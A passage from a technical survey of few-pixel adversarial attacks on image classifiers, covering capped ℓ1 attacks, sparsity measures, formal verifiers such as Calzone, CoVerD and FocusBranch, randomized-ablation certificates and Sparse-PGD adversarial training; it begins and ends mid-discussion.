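In some comparisons, the uncapped search was too weak. On the ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap but on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many changes that fool the model. The cap selected for this setting, 4/255, gave a success rate of 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found. For SLIDE, the capped and uncapped runs also used different projections, so the cap may not be the only cause of the difference in their results.

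Longer searches on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 gave similar results, with ℓ1-APGD keeping 95.8% of its success under the cap and FMN-ℓ1 96.3%. The last few successes depend more on large changes. Across the 18 settings, keeping 95% of the uncapped success required a median cap of 8/255, while keeping 99% required 32/255.

These experiments show that most of the success measured by an ℓ1 test can come from changes that no few-pixel attack could make. They don't show that the classifiers withstand few-pixel attacks, because an image misclassified after a dense change may also be misclassified after a sparse one within the same ℓ1 budget.

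### Adversarially trained classifiers

The results were less uniform for classifiers with adversarial training. Shirian and colleagues again looked for the tightest cap that kept 95% of the success, with budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet:

| Trained against | Data | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 changes | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 64/255 |
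| ℓ∞ changes | CIFAR-10 | no cap met the requirement | 64/255 |
| ℓ∞ changes | ImageNet | no cap met the requirement | 4/255 |

The ℓ1-APGD results may arise because ℓ∞ training protects against faint changes. Any change within a cap of 8/255 is also within the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget, so the errors that remain after such training should need larger changes to some values. But SLIDE lost none of its success on the ImageNet classifier at 4/255, while ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% even at 64/255. The cap an attack needs therefore depends on the search method as well as the classifier.

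On the ℓ1-trained classifier, only 8.65% of the uncapped ℓ1-APGD attacks succeeded. The cap in the table describes how the attack fooled those images and gives little information about the rest.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, examined how sparsity changes under ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2. An ℓp norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. They attacked nine convolutional and transformer networks on four image datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original level, so that the attacks were about equally effective.

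They measured sparsity with the Gini index, borrowed from studies of income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is

(√N − √S) / (√N − 1)

where N is the number of values in the image and S the effective support. It is 1 if a single value carries the whole change and 0 if all values change equally. Both measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of rising steadily towards p = 1. For adversarially trained networks, this peak was also the maximum.

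This doesn't prove that ℓ1.3 budgets are inherently better for finding sparse attacks, because the researchers used ℓ1-APGD for p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. They attribute the unexpected dip at p = 1 mainly to this change of algorithm. Most of their analysis describes ℓ1-APGD's attacks as less sparse than those from Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01. Counts of changed values support this for most networks, although one sentence in the paper gives the opposite order. The algorithm therefore affected sparsity even though the two budgets had almost the same shape.

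After adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image. This is compatible with the finding that ℓ1-APGD relied on large individual changes against ℓ∞-trained classifiers, because an attack can alter nearly every pixel slightly and still depend on a few large changes. The first result comes from counting all changed pixels, however small the change, and the second from capping the size of each change, which restricts only the largest ones. The studies also used different budgets, and Duhme and colleagues trained their networks on a mixture of norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2.

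The choice of measure can also make a dense attack look sparse. Calculated from the median effective supports in the CIFAR-10 cap experiment, the Hoyer measure is 0.91 without the cap and 0.84 with it. Both values are close to the maximum of 1, but neither attack would fit a budget of ten pixels.

### The case for testing ℓ1 anyway

An ℓ1 budget can be a useful threat model even if the attacks it allows aren't sparse. Croce and Hein argue that ℓ1 tests complement ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests because they include changes that leave most of the image effectively untouched. A classifier should give the same answer after such a change, whether it affects four pixels or forty. Their results also show a weakness that the usual tests can miss, since the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 kept only 4.9% accuracy under an ℓ1 budget of ε = 12.

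The ℓ1 budget is also easier to work with than a pixel budget because the set of allowed perturbations is convex and an attack can move gradually between sparse and dense ones.

A proof of robustness over the whole ℓ1 set would rule out few-pixel errors, but a failed ℓ1 attack does not. Even at ε = 12, which covers every four-pixel change, ℓ1-APGD may miss one that causes a misclassification.

A sparse attack is also not a good substitute for an ℓ1 attack. The Pointwise attack, originally designed to change few values, left 71.7% of images correctly classified on the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 at ε = 12, while ℓ1-APGD left 30.2%. Part of this gap comes from ℓ1-APGD's access to gradients, which Pointwise lacks, but Square Attack also works without gradients and left only 52.7%.

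A tester who needs a few-pixel result should therefore run a search that enforces the pixel budget throughout, such as Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS. Reporting the number of changed pixels and the largest change alongside robust accuracy would show readers which kind of error an ℓ1 attack found.

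## Proving that no few-pixel change works

Even if every attack on an image fails, a harmful few-pixel change may still exist. A verifier can determine whether one does, but it has to account for every set of pixels that could be changed. A 28 × 28 grey image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million sets of three and 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five. At a million sets per second, checking the sets of five for a single image would take four weeks. Each pixel can also take a continuous range of brightness values, so checking one set means proving that no combination of those values changes the classification.

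### Bounding the margin

Bound propagation calculates a number that the margin cannot fall below on any allowed image. If the number is positive, the classifier's answer is safe. For a network of ReLUs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each unit in the first layer, find the lowest value l and the highest value u that its input z can take. This input is a linear function of the pixels, so the top-t bound, which adds up the t largest single-pixel effects, gives both values exactly.
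2. Replace each ReLU by straight lines. If l is at least 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Otherwise its output lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line a·z, for any slope a between 0 and 1.
3. Substitute these lines into the next layer. Its inputs then also have linear bounds in terms of the pixels, and the top-t bound applies again.
4. Continue to the last layer and bound the true class's lead over each other class in the same way.

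The two-pixel example from the discussion of convex hulls shows how this can fail. The original image is (0, 0), one pixel may change, and the margin is 0.25 − min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as

0.25 − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The input of the first ReLU is never negative, so that unit passes it on. The input of the second can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the calculation needs a line with some slope a, which gives

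margin ≥ 0.25 − (1 − a)·x₂ − a·x₁

One changed pixel can lower the right-hand side by a or 1 − a, whichever is larger. The best choice is a = ½, which gives a bound of −0.25. The classifier is safe because the true margin never falls below 0.25, but the proof fails because the bound is negative.

Choosing better lines would not help. The top-t bound is the same for the ℓ0 ball and its convex hull, so every inequality in the calculation also holds throughout the hull. A single pass of this kind can therefore succeed only if the network classifies every image in the hull correctly, and here the hull contains the misclassified image (0.5, 0.5).

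Splitting the problem by which input changes does help, and it gives an exact proof in each case. If only x₁ changes, the second ReLU always outputs 0 and the margin is 0.25. If only x₂ changes, the two ReLUs cancel and the margin is again 0.25.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how much the top-t bound can prove without splitting the problem. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset and allowed one pixel to change. The exact numbers of robust images come from Calzone, a verifier that splits the problem. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST.

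| Data and network | Correct | Withstand every one-pixel change | Proved by top-t alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD-trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 83 | 75 | 0 |
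| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The results are poor partly because the calculation picks the worst pixel separately for each unit. A real one-pixel change alters the same pixel for every unit, and that pixel can't be the worst one for all of them. The problem is greatest in convolutional networks, where each early unit depends on only a small window of pixels and one pixel makes up a large part of that window.

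### Covering many pixel sets with one check

A covering design is a list of pixel sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For seven pixels and t = 2, these seven blocks are enough:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block. If a verifier proves that the answer stays the same however the three pixels of a block change, it has also proved this for the three pairs inside the block. Seven successful checks therefore replace 21. However, each check also covers changes to all three pixels at once, which the threat model doesn't allow. A block can therefore fail even when all its pairs are safe, and the verifier then has to check those pairs separately.

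Using larger blocks greatly reduces the number needed. A block of 20 pixels contains 15,504 sets of five, a block of 50 about 2.1 million and a block of 100 about 75 million. Covering all sets of five in a 28 × 28 image therefore takes at least 157 million blocks of 20 pixels, 1.15 million blocks of 50 or 32,000 blocks of 100. Actual designs need more because some sets fall in more than one block.

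Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone at SPLASH 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first few-pixel verifier that is both sound, meaning that it never reports a vulnerable image as robust, and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Calzone first checks a sample of blocks of pixels of various sizes, recording how often each size succeeds and how long a check takes, and uses these figures to work out which block sizes should give the shortest total time. It then covers the image with blocks and checks each one by bound propagation over a box in which all the block's pixels can take any value.

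When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and tries again. If a block of t pixels still fails, Calzone passes it to an exact solver, which either proves the block safe or returns an image that the classifier gets wrong. The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents each uncertain ReLU by an on/off switch. It is slow, so the method depends on settling most blocks before they shrink to t pixels.

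Calzone's successor, CoVerD, uses more efficient coverings. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues describe it in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). Finite geometries, such as the seven-block example above, cover pixel sets with little or no overlap, but they exist only for certain numbers of points. One can start with a geometry that has too many points and delete the surplus. Deleting pixel 7 from the example leaves

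{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5,6}

which still covers each of the 15 remaining pairs exactly once. The blocks now differ in size, which an ordinary covering design doesn't allow but a verifier can handle.

Building several such coverings to see which is fastest would take too much time and memory. CoVerD instead predicts the spread of block sizes from formulas for their mean and variance, uses this prediction to choose a covering, and generates the blocks as it needs them. It was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five.

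Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then replaced the box inside each block with an ℓ0 ball. For a block of 100 pixels and t = 5, this top-t bound subtracts five pixel effects from the margin instead of 100. The verifier can therefore prove larger blocks robust and needs fewer of them. In tests on random blocks of up to 200 pixels, the top-t bound succeeded at least as often as the box bound. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, it made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It sometimes slowed CoVerD down, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes. The top-t bound thus works well once the verifier has limited where the changed pixels can be, although without that limit it proved nothing for half of the networks in the table.

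### FocusBranch

A block confines all the changed pixels to one set. The verifier in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) can instead require only some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set and leave the others free.

FocusBranch divides the ℓ0 ball into overlapping parts called nodes. Each node has a set of pixels S, called the focus set, and a level l. It contains every image with at most t changed pixels, of which at most t − l are outside S. If exactly t pixels change, at least l of them must be in S. For an eight-pixel image with t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the node includes images in which pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 change, because only two of those pixels are outside S, but not images in which pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 change, because three are.

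To bound a linear function over a node, the verifier picks the l pixels in S with the largest harmful effects, then the t − l largest effects among all the other pixels. Suppose the pixels in this example can lower the margin by the following amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

Over the whole ℓ0 ball, the four largest drops in the margin come from pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and total 30. Over the node, the verifier must count pixels 1 and 7, which are in the focus set, before it adds pixels 2 and 4, for a total of 22. If the margin starts at 25, the bound is −5 over the whole ball and 3 over the node, so the node is safe. The verifier applies the same rule to every unit inside the network, which also tightens the lines that replace the ReLUs.

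If a node's bound isn't positive, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways, depending on the size of its focus set:

- If S has more than l pixels, the verifier covers it with smaller focus sets at the same level. The node with S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2 splits into nodes with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, because every pair from S lies in one of these.
- If S has exactly l pixels, the verifier adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 splits into six nodes with three pixels each, one for each other pixel in the image.

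The new nodes together contain exactly the same images as the old one, so proving all of them safe proves the old one safe. A node whose focus set has t pixels and whose level is t cannot split further. If the bound fails to prove such a node safe, MILP determines whether it is.

Proving nodes safe at low levels can greatly reduce the verifier's work. Consider a five-pixel budget on a 28 × 28 image. Every allowed change belongs to at least one of the 784 level-1 nodes, each of which has a single focus pixel. If the verifier proves the node for pixel 3 safe, then no change of up to five pixels that includes pixel 3 works. Suppose the verifier proves 684 of these nodes safe but can't do so for the other 100. At level 2, it only needs to check pairs in which both pixels come from those 100. There are 4,950 such pairs, compared with 306,936 pairs in the whole image and 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five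 pixels.

But a low level also leaves more pixels free, so the bounds are looser and more nodes fail. FocusBranch decides where to start separately for each image. It samples nodes of different sizes and levels, measures how often they are safe and how long they take to bound, and estimates the total time from each starting level. It then picks the fastest plan. A bad estimate can waste time but can't produce a false proof. Level 0 is the whole ℓ0 ball, as when the top-t bound is used without splitting. Level t puts all the changed pixels in the focus set, as CoVerD with top-t bounds does.

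Deng and colleagues tested both kinds of splitting on a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons and a five-pixel budget. The full method proved 61 of 70 cases, compared with 49 without the coverings and 56 without the step that adds a pixel.

### What FocusBranch proved

The main comparison uses nine MNIST and two Fashion-MNIST networks with 100 images each. Deng and colleagues first removed misclassified images and those for which σ-zero or a verifier had already found a successful change within the budget. Each tool had 30 minutes for each remaining image, called a candidate.

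| Pixel budget | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 five-pixel candidates. The time limit disadvantages both older tools, because their developers allowed up to five hours per image.

The candidates exclude images that the networks are known to get wrong, so these shares are not robust accuracies. At five pixels, 641 of the original 1,100 images are certainly robust and another 99 might be, so average robust accuracy is between 58.3% and 67.3%.

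Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from checking many nodes at once on a graphics card, which CoVerD with top-t cannot do. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the harder tests without parallel processing. FocusBranch then proved 432 cases and CoVerD with top-t proved 352. FocusBranch's lead came entirely from fully connected networks, where it proved 292 cases against 197. On convolutional networks, it proved slightly fewer, 140 against 155.

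The chosen starting levels explain this difference. On most of the fully connected networks, nearly all successful proofs started below level t. On the convolutional networks, almost all started at level t, where FocusBranch does essentially what the older tool does. If a node leaves even one changed pixel free, bound propagation can compute each unit's bounds as if that pixel were inside the unit's small window, which makes the bounds too loose. So for convolutional networks, the gain in the main comparison comes mostly from faster processing.

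Small differences between the tools mean little. On one network, FocusBranch proved 15 cases and the older tool proved 18, but when the researchers repeated the run with the same settings, FocusBranch proved 18 and the older tool 12. They attribute this to noise in the timing measurements that both tools use to plan their work.

The networks are also tiny by current standards. On the largest, which has 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues allowed three pixels and tried only ten images. FocusBranch proved eight of nine candidates robust, in an average of 13 minutes each. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues again allowed three pixels and tried ten images, using a network of 4,852 neurons. The network classified nine images correctly. Four of these had known three-pixel errors, and FocusBranch proved four of the other five robust, so robust accuracy on the ten images is 40% or 50%. Attackers run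 much larger tests, with 20 pixels on ResNets, and no verifier here can check whether those results are close to the true robust accuracy.

Software errors can also invalidate a proof. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation, out of their comparison because it reported some images as verified even though other tools had found successful attacks on them. The underlying method is sound, but the code for ℓ0 balls assumed that every input value lies between 0 and 1. Many networks rescale their inputs to a different range, so the calculation covers the wrong set of images. A tester should check that the verifier uses the network's actual input range and attack some of the "verified" images, since one successful attack within the budget reveals a fault.

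### Exact counts and the attack literature

An exact count measures robustness on the tested images rather than bounding it from above or below, so it can show how vulnerable a network is without depending on the strength of an attack. Six of the networks tested by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen seem to reappear in the FocusBranch experiments, with the same numbers of correctly classified images. Combining the two studies shows how many of 100 images each network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Where a range appears, the lower number is proved and the upper number also includes undecided images.

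| Data and network | Unaltered | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD-trained | 99 | 97 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 69–73 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 94 | 93 | 84 | 74 | 67 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD-trained | 83 | 75 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 |
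| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 86 | 83 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 |

Changing one pixel is enough to make these networks misclassify between 1% and 10% of the images they otherwise get right. Changing five is enough for at least 20% on every network, so a one-pixel test would misleadingly make them look almost immune.

On the CIFAR-10 network, 61 of the 70 correctly classified images withstand every one-pixel change, leaving nine (12.9%) that do not. In the original experiment by Su and colleagues, changing one pixel overturned 22.60% to 35.20% of correct answers on CIFAR-10. An attack's measured success rate can only understate the true rate, so these higher figures don't mean the attack exaggerated the problem.

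The difference must therefore come from the networks, the images or chance. The verified network is small and was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, whereas the original three had ordinary training. It also labels only 70% of the images correctly, and those may be the easier ones. Chance matters because nine out of 70 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 23%.

The exact count does show that a CIFAR-10 classifier can withstand every one-pixel change on most of the images it classifies correctly. It would also be a good test for attacks. If a one-pixel attack on this network succeeded on only six of the nine vulnerable images, a tester would know that it misses a third of them. The comparison would need the same 100 images and network, and would take little computation because the network is small.

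### Voting on randomly chosen pixels

Certification is also possible for large networks if one changes the classifier. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a classifier that gives a base network only k randomly chosen pixels out of d and has it label the image from those. The classifier repeats this with many random selections and returns the most common label.

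Suppose an attacker changes t pixels. If a selection contains none of them, the base network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same label. Only selections with at least one changed pixel can produce a different vote. The probability of such a selection is

Δ = 1 − C(d − t, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the votes by at most Δ. If that share is above ½ + Δ, the label keeps more than half of the votes and still wins.

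For an MNIST image, d is 784. With k = 45 and eight changed pixels, the chance of missing all eight is

739/784 · 738/783 · … · 732/777 ≈ 0.62

so Δ is about 0.38, and the winning label needs a share above 0.88. The required share depends on how many pixels the base network sees:

| Changed pixels | Share needed, k = 45 | Share needed, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
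| 8 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 12 | impossible | 0.77 |

Keeping fewer pixels makes a selection less likely to include a changed pixel, but the base network then sees less of the image and makes more mistakes. With k = 45 pixels kept, this rule cannot certify robustness to 12 changed pixels, even if every vote agrees.

The argument does not depend on the internals of the base network, so it works for a network of any size and for changes of any brightness or colour. But there are too many possible selections to count every vote, so the classifier has to estimate the share from a sample. With 10,000 random selections, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at most 0.019 below the observed one. Certifying eight pixels at k = 45 would then require an observed share of about 0.90. Unlike a verifier's proof, the certificate has a small chance of being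 wrong, and each image needs 10,000 runs of the base network.

Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of eight pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, meaning that for at least half of the test images, no change to that many pixels can alter the answer. A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues, which adds random noise instead of removing pixels, reached four on MNIST and one on ImageNet. FocusBranch proved six-pixel robustness for 38% of the images across its nine MNIST tests. Ablation thus certifies larger changes, but only for its own voting classifier, so a tester can't use it to check whether an existing network is robust.

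Against actual attacks on MNIST, the ablation classifier withstood changes to a median of 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, but its accuracy was about 2.3% lower. The certified figure of eight pixels may be lower than 31 because the attacks missed smaller changes that work, or because the certificate assumes that every selection containing a changed pixel will be misclassified, which is probably far too pessimistic.

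The rule also doesn't account for how the remaining votes are divided. An attack can move at most a share Δ of the votes from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. With eight pixels and k = 45, the lead has to exceed 76 percentage points. A label with 80% of the votes passes this test if the runner-up has 3%, although it fails the simpler rule.

Levine and Feizi adapted ablation to patch attacks in 2020. In a patch attack, all the changed pixels lie in one connected region, so the kept pixels can form a regular pattern instead of a random one. If each vote uses four neighbouring columns of a 28-column image, wrapping around at the edge, there are only 28 possible votes, and the classifier can count them exactly. A patch five columns wide affects eight of these votes, but five scattered pixels could affect 20, so this advantage doesn't extend to few-pixel attacks.

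## Making classifiers resist few-pixel changes

To make a classifier resist few-pixel attacks, a developer can retrain it on attacked images, limit how much a few input values can contribute to its output, clean each image before classifying it, or add a detector that flags attacked images. Retraining has the most detailed measurements, and its success depends heavily on which attack generates the training images.

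Zhong and Liu compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in seven ways. The table gives their robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of two gradient searches and one random search.

| Training | Unaltered images | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 (four models) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
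| ℓ2 changes of 0.5 (four models) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1 changes of 12 (two models) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD0 (two models) | 77.5–90.0% | 13.9–15.1% | 5.6–7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, standard | 84.5% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, TRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

For the last three rows, Zhong and Liu trained separate models for each pixel budget, and the accuracy on unaltered images is for the 20-pixel models.

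Training on few-pixel changes helps only if a strong attack generates them. Models trained with PGD0 saw few-pixel changes during training, but against ten-pixel attacks they did worse than every model trained for another norm. A network trained with Sparse-PGD and TRADES kept 61.7% accuracy against 20-pixel attacks and lost only about four points on unaltered images.

### How good a substitute ℓ1 training is

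When an attack can change 20 pixels, ℓ1 training gives more protection than ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because the ℓ1 norm is the tightest convex relaxation of the number of changed pixels and ℓ1 attacks produce fairly sparse changes. But the protection is modest, and the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The two ℓ1-trained models misclassify about a fifth to a quarter of them.

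At ten pixels the advantage is less clear. Two ℓ2-trained models with a larger network reach 43.1% and 43.8%, about the same as the ℓ1-trained ones, and label more than 91% of unaltered images correctly. An ℓ2-trained model with the same network as the ℓ1-trained ones reaches only 34.5%.

The comparison is also unfair to ℓ1 training because the budgets don't match. An ℓ1 budget of 12 covers every four-pixel change, whereas a 20-pixel change can have an ℓ1 norm of up to 60. The better ℓ1-trained model falls further behind the TRADES model as the pixel budget grows, as it should if the mismatch matters. It trails by 9 percentage points on unaltered images, 26 at ten pixels, 35 at 15 and 45 at 20.

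Sparse-PGD's results also depend heavily on the training budget. When Zhong and Liu let the training attack change only 20 pixels, the same number as in the test, the TRADES version reached 34.0%. That is twice the ℓ1 result but far below the 61.7% reached with a training budget of 120 pixels. The larger budget therefore accounts for more than half of the 45-point gap at 20 pixels. An ℓ1-trained model might also improve with a larger ε, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

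A budget of ε = 60 would cover all 20-pixel changes, but it would also cover changes of about five brightness steps to all 3,072 values. The network would therefore have to learn to resist many changes that no few-pixel attacker can make. A fairer test of current ℓ1 training would use four pixels, but these tables start at ten pixels.

The results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, are similar. Zhong and Liu tested ten-pixel changes against ℓ1 models trained for ε = 6, so the largest possible change was again five times the training budget. Robust accuracy was 17.3% and 18.5% with ℓ1 training, 41.6% with standard Sparse-PGD training and 50.2% with TRADES. The TRADES model labelled 70.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74.3% for an ordinarily trained model.

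Training on few-pixel attacks is therefore the better choice when they are the main concern. ℓ1 training makes more sense when the threat model also includes denser changes within an ℓ1 budget.

### Patches lower the best scores

The 61.7% is an upper bound, and another experiment by Zhong and Liu suggests it is much too high. They also attacked their models with small square patches of any position and colours. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every attack with two of them is also a permitted 20-pixel attack. A model's accuracy under all 20-pixel changes therefore can't be higher than its accuracy under these patches.

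| Model trained with Sparse-PGD | Scattered pixels | Two square patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (at most 18 pixels) |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (at most 200 pixels) |

The labels and the accuracies on unaltered images suggest that both columns show the same models. If so, the standard test missed errors on at least 15% of the CIFAR-10 images and about half of the ImageNet-100 images. The patch result for CIFAR-10 is also well below the 56.3% accuracy left by Sparse-AutoAttack and Gradient-guided Random Search together.

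Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a failure on a type of change that the model had not seen in training. The shape of the changes was new to the model, but they lie within the pixel budget, so the results are also evidence against the claim of few-pixel robustness.

A patch search probably succeeds because it has far fewer candidates to try. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, so there are about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with more than 10^41 sets of 20 pixels. Neighbouring pixels also fall under the same filters and can reinforce each other. A search that exchanges scattered pixels may never assemble a patch if the patch's first few pixels have little effect on their own.

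Testers should therefore use patches that fit the pixel budget in addition to the standard attacks. The ranking of training methods in the first table is still based on attacks that change scattered pixels, because Zhong and Liu did not include the ℓ1- and ℓ2-trained models in the patch comparison.

Training on patches makes classifiers more resistant to them. A CIFAR-10 model trained on 3 × 3 patches had 72.3% accuracy against two such patches and 87.9% on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100, training on 10 × 10 patches raised accuracy under attack from 10.0% to 35.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.2% to 81.6%.

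### Training with Sparse-PGD

For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the trainer runs Sparse-PGD for 20 steps and then updates the network once on the altered images. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly 20 times as much computation as usual. Random search is unsuitable here because it finds few effective changes in so few steps. When Zhong and Liu trained with 20 steps of Sparse-RS, a random search attack, the resulting network had negligible robustness.

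They changed three things about the attack for training. The largest gain came from letting it alter more pixels than the final test allows:

| Pixels allowed in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

One likely reason is that an attack with only 20 steps often picks the wrong pixels, and a larger budget makes it more likely to include some harmful ones. Beyond 120 pixels, about 12% of the image, the extra changes may hide too much of the object.

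They also chose at random between Sparse-PGD's two gradients for each training batch, which gave 61.7% robust accuracy. Switching every five epochs gave 51.5%, using only the projected gradient gave 41.5%, and using only the unprojected one gave 39.4%. A network trained against only one version of the attack may learn to resist only that version.

The third change was to restart the search less often. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts leave few steps to improve a promising set of pixels. Restarting only after the selected pixels had stayed the same for ten steps, instead of the usual three, raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%.

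### What TRADES adds

Standard adversarial training updates the network only on attacked images. TRADES uses the original image too, and minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

where f gives the class probabilities, L is the usual loss for the correct label y, and β sets the weight of the second term. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on original images. The second rewards giving the same answer after the attack.

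Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. The first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

With β = 6, the total loss is about 1.46, nearly all of it from the disagreement term. Standard adversarial training would compute the loss on the attacked image alone, which gives −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

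In Zhong and Liu's version, Sparse-PGD still searches for changes that raise the ordinary loss, and training uses the TRADES formula only to update the network's weights. Compared with standard training, this version improved accuracy under 20-pixel attacks by 25.5 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 5.3 points.

Standard training with Sparse-PGD was also less stable, which makes its results harder to interpret. The model trained for 15-pixel changes reached 37.6% accuracy at 15 pixels, barely more than the 20-pixel model reached at 20. In the separate tests with different pixel budgets described earlier, the 20-pixel model kept 47.2% accuracy at 15 pixels under random search. The 20-pixel model seems to have done better at 15 pixels than the model trained for that budget, so a single training run is weak evidence of the best result this method can give.

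### Why one-step training collapses

Training would take much less compute if the attack took one step instead of 20, because each batch would need two forward-backward passes instead of 21. One-step training works for some other norms but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but stays vulnerable to stronger ones.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) traces this collapse to poorly chosen pixel positions. A one-step attack has to choose all its positions from a single gradient, which poorly predicts the effect of fully changing a pixel. The network can then learn to make the gradient point to harmless pixels, so the training attack fails even though the harmful pixels remain. The later conference version, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against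 ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), adds that remedies developed for other norms don't fully solve the problem. Letting the training attack change more pixels improves its choice of positions only to some extent.

Zhong and colleagues also find that the loss surface is rougher for ℓ0 training than for ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 training, which makes the collapse worse. The size of the allowed sets helps to explain the roughness. For a CIFAR-10 image, two attacked versions of the same picture can lie at most this far apart in ℓ2 distance:

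| Allowed changes | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 3.5 |
| ℓ1 budget of 12, within the box | 4.9 |
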